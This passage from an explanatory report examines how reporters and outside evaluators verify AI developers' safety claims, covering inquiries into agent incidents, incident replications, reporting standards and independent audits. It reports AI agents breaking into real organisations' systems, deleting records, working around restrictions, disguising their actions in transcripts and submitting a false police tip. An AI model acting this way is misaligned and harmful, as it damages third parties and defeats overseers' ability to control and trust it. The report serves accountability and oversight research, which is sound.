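Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement did not cover the extent of the damage, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The June alert fell within the period, but the decision to let the test continue was not among the questions.

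The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the main conditions METR had already described for a thorough inquiry. OpenAI met some of them.

| What METR wanted for a full inquiry | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents |
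| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the prototype either, because it had locked the model away after the incident.

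The researchers' access improved over time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, it invited them back twice, for six days in total, and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This second set came from a simple search for agents that had used the board, so there was much less room for a misleading selection. The researchers say both return visits substantially deepened their understanding.

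OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from more than 100 in the private version. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims, so their report of 26 August is not an audit of the one OpenAI published that day.

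Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called METR and Redwood "independent testing organizations". That is fair, but OpenAI gave the researchers free credits for its models, and they used an estimated $400,000 worth. They took no fee, and credits are less worrying than a fee of that size because they can't pay anyone's salary. The researchers needed the computing because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and nobody could have read over a thousand of them in six days.

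I think two other consequences of the arrangement matter more than the money. First, OpenAI controlled how fast the researchers could work. It raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute when they asked, but a less helpful company could have refused. Second, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A rival's model would have been a useful check, but to use one, OpenAI would presumably have had to let a competitor process its confidential records.

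The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had disguised actions in the record. The cases the researchers found were all small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

The investigators say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. This may be the most serious limit on their independence. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need an invitation to the next inquiry have a reason to soften their criticism in this one, regardless of who pays for the computing.

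### A rival's disclosure sends Anthropic back to its records

OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic found three incidents by the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Claude models were doing hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

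Anthropic praised OpenAI for its openness, then listed how its own incidents differed. It said that it had found them through its own review, that it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and that its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* added two alignment problems to the explanation. On 9 September, Anthropic published a long reassessment that changed much of the July account.

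| Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic on 9 September |
| --- | --- |
| Three incidents, from a search of 141,006 test runs | Four incidents, because the search had missed a set of transcripts |
| The models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation | This claim was too strong, because it relied on what the models had written about their beliefs |
| The newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real | It may have been luck, since the model continued on most reruns |
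| Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data | Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

The second change is the most important. Anthropic edited the evidence shown to Claude Mythos 5 and reran the model from various points in its transcript. When the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted almost the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue the task.

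The Next Web covered the September document in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, but wrote that the test environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". Anthropic had just withdrawn that explanation as too strong. As with Jackson and Ford's line about the answers, the old account was simpler and had been around for weeks. Lack of access can't explain either mistake, because the revisions were in the documents the stories covered.

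SecurityWeek gave a better account of how the fourth incident came to light. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved Anthropic's records before METR published anything. Under the agreement, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those it had at OpenAI. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

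Reporters had little to check Anthropic's account against, because the company did not name the organisations. Irregular was a possible witness but shared responsibility for the misconfiguration. Anthropic did publish the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone could examine that case in detail. The public learned of a separate incident from the UK AI Security Institute rather than from Anthropic. The Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's own testing.

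### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, three days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a case.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police made the incident public on the morning or early afternoon of 9 October, before Anthropic published its own report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The report, published the same day, covered other unintended actions on real websites, some run by government bodies. Anthropic said most of these actions were cases of "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of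 stopping.

The police gave reporters several facts that Anthropic could not establish alone. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that police said they were unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to police. This confirmed that the tip had been submitted and that it had probably wasted no detective's time. The police also objected on behalf of "real victims, grieving families", which gave the story a different emphasis from a company's report on its tests.

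They could not show why the model had sent the tip or how many similar cases there were, so reporters still depended on Anthropic for that information.

The same AP story cites no second witness for another incident, in which a model submitted forms to a different government website when it should have stopped. The story does not identify the site or quote the agency. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved, so there were people who could have confirmed the details, but reporters didn't know whom to call.

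It is also unclear whether Anthropic's September search found the false tip, which was in the police site's records by then. The company had scanned 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its hacking tests, and reported nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. That statement is consistent with Anthropic having missed the tip, left that test out of the search, or found the tip and ranked it as less serious.

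Reprints again made one newsroom's work look like several. The *Winnipeg Free Press* site (Anderson, 2026) and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* (2026) both carried the same AP report, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Two American radio stations, Newsradio 95 WXTK (2026) in Massachusetts and KFBK News Radio (2026) in California, also ran the same story, *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues*. Both stations' pages carry the tag "ai-assisted".

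The police's reaction changed some of the headlines. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) led with that reaction. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) led with Anthropic's disclosure, in stronger terms than anything in the AP story, in which the models submitted forms.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, compiled the story from other outlets' reports and told readers that nobody knew which model was involved, although Anthropic had named it the day before. This is one of the clearest cases of churnalism among the AI examples, since reading the company's announcement would have answered the question.

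### The coverage check

| Question | Hugging Face | Anthropic's hacking exercises | The false tip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the reporter quote anyone independent? | Axios used Hugging Face's own account. Tarre opened with OpenAI's. | The Next Web and SecurityWeek took the facts of the incidents from Anthropic. | Anderson and CBS News used the police statement. |
| Does the reporter make clear whose account it is? | Yes, in Axios and Tarre. | Partly. The Next Web quoted Anthropic but stated the model's belief as fact. | Yes. Anderson separated what Anthropic said from what the police said. |
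| Does the reporter give the test conditions? | Axios and Tarre mentioned the reduced safeguards. | The Next Web gave the misconfiguration and the missing safeguards. | Anderson described the task. |
| Does the reporter give the main limitation stated in the source? | Fortune reported the narrow dates of METR's inquiry, but had them start on 7 July instead of 26 June. | The Next Web missed the withdrawal of the July explanation. | Anderson reported that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded. |
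| Did anyone correct the story or follow it up? | Axios returned to it in August and September. | SecurityWeek reported the fourth incident. | CBS News updated its story the same day. |

The workload explanation predicts that reporters won't return to old results. In these incidents they did, but mostly when a company or its invited investigators published something new, so the companies largely determined when even the follow-ups appeared.

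### Rebuilding the incidents

Outsiders can also test a company's explanation without seeing its records. In November 2026, Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported agent incidents offline to see whether current models would repeat them (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*).

In one of their examples, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database in 2025. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. The researchers built a version with a shared database and a matched control in which the agent's tests used a temporary one. Models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which is good evidence that sharing a database can lead to this kind of deletion.

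They made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, giving each model three attempts under each condition. The main runs produced 6,439 finished sessions. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the suspected cause, and in at most 1% of controls.

Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker. In those, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as the shared database. Warning the agent about the specific hazard reduced the rate of harm in all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate was 83% to 98%.

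According to the paper's abstract, the method reproduced the harm in 89% of replications. Reporters should handle that figure carefully. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. The researchers reached 89% by reproducing the harm in 39 more, 23 with older or weaker models and 16 by changing the replication. Their statistical test firmly supported the reported cause in only 32.

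Individual verdicts are also less reliable than the averages. When the researchers repeated 15 replications 30 times each with one model, the outcomes were consistent and the controls caused no harm in 600 sessions. But when another AI system rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original versions, only six gave the same result on whether the harm recurred. The result seems to depend heavily on how the builder fills in details the report leaves out.

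The researchers could rebuild only the first step of the Hugging Face incident, when agents start to coordinate. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave half of them a task they could not finish. When the settings listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for help, but none of the 70 posted when the settings listed something else.

The replication makes that part of OpenAI's account more believable, but Haiku was not one of the models involved in the real incident. There, an agent also set up the board itself, whereas the replication provided one. The break-in depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that an offline test could not reproduce.

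The researchers also compared each of 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could find. They confirmed 168, corrected 76 and could not confirm seven. The sources contradicted the other two. In one of those, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster's investigation had found human error. Most corrections were to a number, a date or a model's name. AI agents had compiled the records, so some of those mistakes may be theirs rather than the reporters'.

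A replication can show that a stated cause is plausible, or cast doubt on it if it makes no difference to the result. Anthropic's September reruns applied similar logic to the actual model and transcript, and overturned the company's July explanation. But a replication can't establish what happened on a particular day, partly because the people who build it start from the published account and add as little as possible. A replication based on OpenAI's July post would not have uncovered the 27 June alert, nor would one based on Anthropic's have uncovered the fourth break-in.

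## What developers could publish and what reporters can check

Anyone who reconstructs an AI incident or reports on a safety test has to start from the developer's published account. A fuller account would help all of them, including those who will never get special access to the model.

### What a test report should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) relevant to chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, which the researchers refined with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

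Suppose a developer writes, "Our model scored 55% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, so it would not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon." Three of the criteria ask for information that readers need to judge this claim:

- Which scores would have led to a different conclusion, and did the developer decide this before the test? A limit of 60% means much less if the developer chose it after seeing the 55%.
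- How uncertain is the score? With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the true score could be above the limit. With 1,000 questions, it runs from 52% to 58%.
- How well do people do on the same test? If trained virologists average 40%, a score of 55% isn't reassuring.

A better version would take only two sentences, both of which a reporter could use: "Before testing, we decided that a score below 60%, the average for 30 biology students, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this ability. In a single run of 1,000 questions, it scored 55% (95% confidence interval 52% to 58%)."

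Under STREAM, this information has to be in the report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. Developers may leave out details that could help an attacker, as long as an outside body sees them and vouches for them in the report. But STREAM grades only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report could meet the standard even if the test was badly flawed.

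Three of the same researchers then graded reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found that, of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. For instance, no report included a sample question or made clear which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

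One of their examples shows how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct answer per question. The test's designers later ran a harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had named the version it used but had not explained that an easier test might hide a difference.

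Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models and gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, the model was ahead of human experts on three of six tests and possibly level with them on the rest. This comparison is rough, because the experts had taken the harder version of one test, but it still gives a very different impression of the model than Google's did.

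### Bigger claims, less evidence

In most machine learning research, an important result comes with enough material for others to repeat it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that important results in AI safety often do not. They rate the reproducibility of ordinary image recognition results as high, because the code and test images are public. They rate it as low for safety benchmark scores and "near zero" for a developer's overall conclusion about large-scale risk.

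The researchers based these ratings largely on their own judgement, informed by published transparency rankings, and did not count individual claims. The pattern does fit their example, Mythos Preview, where outsiders could eventually check many of the individual software flaws but not the much bigger claim that the model was too dangerous for general release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to make authors list every safety claim in a paper. For each claim, the authors would state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards. The strength of the claim would depend on who could examine the evidence.

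| Who can examine the evidence | When this applies | How authors may use the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone | Publishing the material adds little risk | As an ordinary research finding |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | Publishing is risky, but private review is possible | As strong evidence, with qualifications |
| Nobody outside | Even private review is impossible | As background, but not to show that a model is safe enough to release |

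Some tests have to stay secret. A set of questions about making a nerve agent, with model answers, could help someone make one. The researchers say their rules never require publication in such cases. Medical ethics boards and security teams already review sensitive material in private, and authors who can't allow even private review would have to claim less.

Reviewers who see the material privately might leak it or have ties to the company. The proposal would exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years and log who opened what. A more practical limit is that the trial panel would handle at most five papers per conference.

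Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues think developers value the legitimacy of peer review too much to do that. This is their weakest reply, because the announcements about GPT-4, Opus 4, Mythos Preview and ChatGPT users in distress all appeared in the developers' own documents, which conference rules wouldn't cover. Reporters could still apply the last row of the table. If nobody outside the company can examine the evidence, a story shouldn't state as fact that a model is safe or dangerous.

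Research papers don't set a very high standard for independent verification. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), none of ten papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. With so few papers and only one person judging them, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

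### Complete paperwork and good testing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built *Evaluation Cards*, an online tool that gathers published test results and flags what is missing. It is built around four questions: whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources agree.

They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

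These details can greatly affect scores. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the same mathematics test, probably because their setups differed.

The database mostly covers public benchmarks and probably misses many of the private tests in system cards, so the 96.5% does not measure how well developers report safety tests. Some settings may also have been available in sources the database didn't include.

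Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of good testing. A developer could document a very easy test perfectly. To discourage safetywashing, the tool gives no grades or pass marks, though the researchers admit they can't fully prevent the misreading. STREAM is probably more exposed to the problem because it awards points, and a developer could quote a score such as 26 out of 28 in a press release.

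### Two critical readings

The website AI Lab Watch tracks what AI companies do about safety. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, read the companies' reports on their models' dangerous abilities and published his conclusions in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). His main complaint is that companies publish scores without explaining why the scores mean that a model is safe.

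OpenAI, for example, said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not say what result would have meant the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks but gave no score, although Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

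The second complaint concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers who give a model poor tools or too few attempts will underestimate it. A model that succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Google DeepMind once raised a score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

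Stein-Perlman calls these elicitation examples cherry-picked, so they can't show how often developers underestimate their models. A badly supported claim can also be true. For example, Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, although Meta's reasoning was wrong.

A year later, researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal tools, on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers couldn't use.

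The researchers were more worried about bad results under a reassuring headline. In the card, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in other text and at handling conversations about self-harm.

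Like OpenAI's 65% reduction, "seven times" means little without the underlying rates. Simula's summary gives only the ratio, so a reporter would need to look up the rates in the card.

Simula's criticism also shows why a detailed card can bring a developer bad publicity. Anthropic had published the results that Simula objected to, and Simula judged the company more open than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about test answers getting into training data. A reporter who ranks companies by the number of alarming findings in their cards may just be ranking them by how much they disclose.

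### What a reporter can check in an hour

The quickest check is whether the safety report exists. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the omission with promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at international meetings in 2023 and 2024. Nolan and Kahn also asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and got no direct answer.

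Google told *Fortune* on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". It had published one by 9 June, when Stein-Perlman criticised the report's biology results. Reed and colleagues used a version dated 27 June. The reporters didn't need technical skill or access to the model to check whether Google had published a report, only the text of the promises, the relevant dates and a press contact.

The same kind of check worked in July, when xAI released Grok 4. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted that xAI had made commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul similar to the White House ones, which it had not signed. The company did not answer questions about a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results.

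Nolan could show that xAI had published no report, but not that it had run no tests, and the headline rightly made only the first claim. The story also quoted an Anthropic researcher who called the missing report "reckless". He was independent of xAI but worked for a competitor, as the story made clear.

If a report exists, a reporter can then ask who ran the test. "External testing" might mean that outsiders designed and ran it, or only that they reviewed some questions. Staufer and colleagues (2025) found in *Audit Cards* that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. A reporter can ask the company about all of these in one email.

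The last quick check is to find each number from the announcement in the longer document. This would have caught the wrong attack speed in Anthropic's espionage post and the small sample behind Mythos Preview's "thousands" of flaws. Even *Evaluation Cards*, a paper that studies reporting, has a mismatch, with 10 interviews in its abstract and 12 in its text.

A reporter can't read a whole system card in an hour, but searching for the headline number and reading the pages around it is realistic. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and a blogger who regularly reviews these documents admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* to skipping parts. In the trial of health press releases, reporters almost never explained whether a study could show cause and effect unless the release did, which suggests that few look beyond the release.

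### A week, or never

With a week, a newsroom can test a public model itself. Suppose a company says its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a reporter tries 50 without getting a harmful answer. The chance of that result is about 61% if the model really fails 1% of the time, and about 8% if it fails 5% of the time. Fifty attempts can therefore expose a badly exaggerated claim, but they can't confirm the 99% figure.

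The reporter also has to test the same version with the same safeguards, which isn't always possible even with a public model. Simula found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduced performance on some advanced tasks and had not told users, so a reporter who got a poor answer might be measuring the safeguard rather than the model.

Independent use after a model's release can contradict the company's claims. Google's announcement of its language model PaLM made it look stronger than OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* explains that people later came to see PaLM as the weaker model for most purposes, partly because asking it to reason step by step often made its answers worse. The article adds that companies can exaggerate unintentionally because a model's performance is hard to measure.

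A week also gives reporters time to find independent experts and have them read the document. For Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a reporter asked José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on AI testing, about the methods behind some alarming results. He said AI evaluation was "in disarray". Such an expert can judge whether a test supports its headline without using the model.

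Reporters can't check some claims, however much time they have. They can't test an unreleased model, read users' private conversations or find out which tests a company ran but didn't publish. They can also lose access to a model. When Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had already shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide to comply with a US export order. In these cases, a reporter can ask for the evidence, report any refusal and tell readers that nobody outside the company has checked the claim.

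### An announcement, rewritten

Here is an invented announcement from an invented company:

> Harbor 2 is Northlake's safest model ever. In rigorous testing informed by external experts, it blocked 99% of cyberattack requests, cutting harmful responses by 75%.

In its equally invented system card, Northlake gives more detail. Its staff wrote 400 requests, and two outside consultants commented on a draft of them. Harbor 2 refused 396 and the previous model refused 384, so harmful answers fell from 16 to four. Northlake ran the test with all safeguards on, though business customers can turn some of them off. It sent each request only once. A news paragraph could read:

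> Northlake says that in its own test, its new AI model, Harbor 2, refused 396 of 400 requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 384 for its previous model. The test used safeguards that business customers can partly switch off, and did not include repeated attempts to get round a refusal. Northlake said no outside organisation had repeated the test.

The new paragraph is about twice as long as the announcement, but it includes the main test conditions and makes clear whose result it is. It leaves out the 75% figure, which is correct but makes a difference of 12 answers sound larger. It also replaces "informed by external experts" with what the company said when the reporter asked. An honest headline would be "Northlake says AI model refused 99% of hacking requests in its own test". The shorter "New AI model blocks 99% of cyberattacks" would be wrong, because the model refused requests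 and did not stop any attacks.

### Would better checking change what developers do?

One group of researchers has used evolutionary game theory in two papers to ask whether journalism could push developers towards safety. In their models, people copy the strategies that earn more.

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), developers choose whether to make safe or unsafe products. Users can always adopt a product, never adopt it, or follow one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates and charges for its work. The other is free and guesses. In one of the paper's examples, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The investigating outlet is right 90% of the time and costs the user 0.05. On average, the user earns:

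| User's strategy | If the product is safe | If it is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopt | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Follow the free outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Follow the investigating outlet | 0.31 | −0.13 |

With these numbers, users do best by following the investigating outlet when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, they do better by avoiding AI. Above it, they do better by trusting every developer and saving the cost of the news.

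A developer earns 0.4 for each user who adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.2. The investigating outlet recommends 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, so a developer earns 0.32 more per follower of that outlet if its product is safe. Safety therefore increases profit only if more than 62.5% of users follow the outlet. If the outlet were right less than 75% of the time, safety would reduce profit even if everyone followed it.

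This produces a cycle. Good journalism leads developers to make safe products, so users stop paying for journalism, unsafe products return, and users need it again. The outcome also depends on the starting point. When half the developers began as safe, the cycle continued, but when only 45% did, the population ended up with unsafe products that nobody used. With somewhat different costs, 38.6% of the starting points tested ended that way. In simulations of smaller groups, where players sometimes switched strategy at random, the population could recover.

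The model assumes that newsrooms can make their reporting more accurate by spending more. That is reasonable when the obstacle is a reporter's workload. But when the company controls access, a newsroom could spend heavily and still have to guess, and its readers would pay for reporting no more accurate than a coin toss. The model's free outlet, which guesses, also doesn't fit churnalism well. Guessing warns readers about half of all unsafe products, while an outlet that repeats every company's reassurances would warn them about none.

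Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge other simplifying assumptions, namely that each user follows a single outlet, that outlets have no bias, and that only users suffer from an unsafe product. The last assumption excludes cases such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim was not the model's user.

The other model, in *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), adds regulators and treats commentators as players with interests of their own. Commentators can pay to investigate, which makes their recommendation correct, or save the money and risk a mistake. Being right improves their reputation and being wrong damages it. The paper's payoffs imply that investigating is worthwhile when

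cost < share of users who follow commentators × chance that an unresearched recommendation is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong).

Suppose half of users follow commentators, unresearched recommendations are wrong half the time, and commentators gain 1 for a correct recommendation and lose 1 for a wrong one. Investigating is then worthwhile if the effort it takes is less than 0.5 on the same scale. With no penalty for mistakes, that limit falls to 0.25. A small penalty seems realistic for AI news, because SecurityWeek's story still had the wrong attack speed 11 months after Anthropic corrected the figure.

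Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. Investigating regulators protects users less directly, because users who learn that a regulator is good may still adopt an unsafe product before the regulator punishes its developer. Balabanova and colleagues, who also had two language models play all four roles in single-round games, conclude that effective governance depends on managing the costs of and incentives for high-quality commentary. Neither paper tests its model on real newsrooms, so the numbers illustrate how the incentives might work but don't measure how strong they are.

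Both models also leave out the developer's control over what commentators can see. A developer could make its claims easier for everyone to investigate by publishing its thresholds, test conditions and human comparisons in one place, or harder by withholding them. Under the second model, that choice alone could determine whether a newsroom checks a claim or repeats it.

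## Outside evaluators: access, independence and the right to publish

Reporters can't check some safety claims because the evidence never leaves the company. Independent evaluators can check them only with access to the company, which requires either the developer's permission or a law. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The two companies have since kept that promise to quite different degrees.

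### What an audit could establish

The most detailed plan for such checks predates the promises. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publishing more information would be enough, because some details should stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them.

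The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, because a favourable finding about the main product can be correct and still mislead people if staff are using a riskier version internally.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, according to how far outsiders can rely on the result.

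| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, using the model from outside, with some internal documents | In three weeks, "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Months, with deeper access to models, internal records and staff interviews | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, long-running concealment |
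| 3 (high) | Years, with access to every model and decision | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous, with several audit teams and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch lies. Level 1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if people invested heavily in the technology.

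Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Leading AI developers can afford that, so money is probably not the main obstacle. The obstacles they name are keeping standards high enough that audits don't become box-ticking, training auditors quickly, giving companies stronger reasons to take part, and building the tools for levels 3 and 4.

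Six of the paper's 48 authors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which OpenAI later chose as evaluators. These six know evaluation work well, and their employers stand to get more of it if the proposal succeeds.

### What the evaluators may see and say

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It gave the six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

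OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
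- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They make a useful comparison with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each member of staff |
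| Who pays? | METR takes no fee. Anthropic supplies free use of its models. | Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI covers computing and equipment. |
| What does it see? | Internal tools and data, with staff interviews | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Who can redact or block? | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto a report. | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI. |
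| Can it say so publicly? | Yes, including whether its findings depended on redacted material | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI declined |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least somebody outside management will see them.

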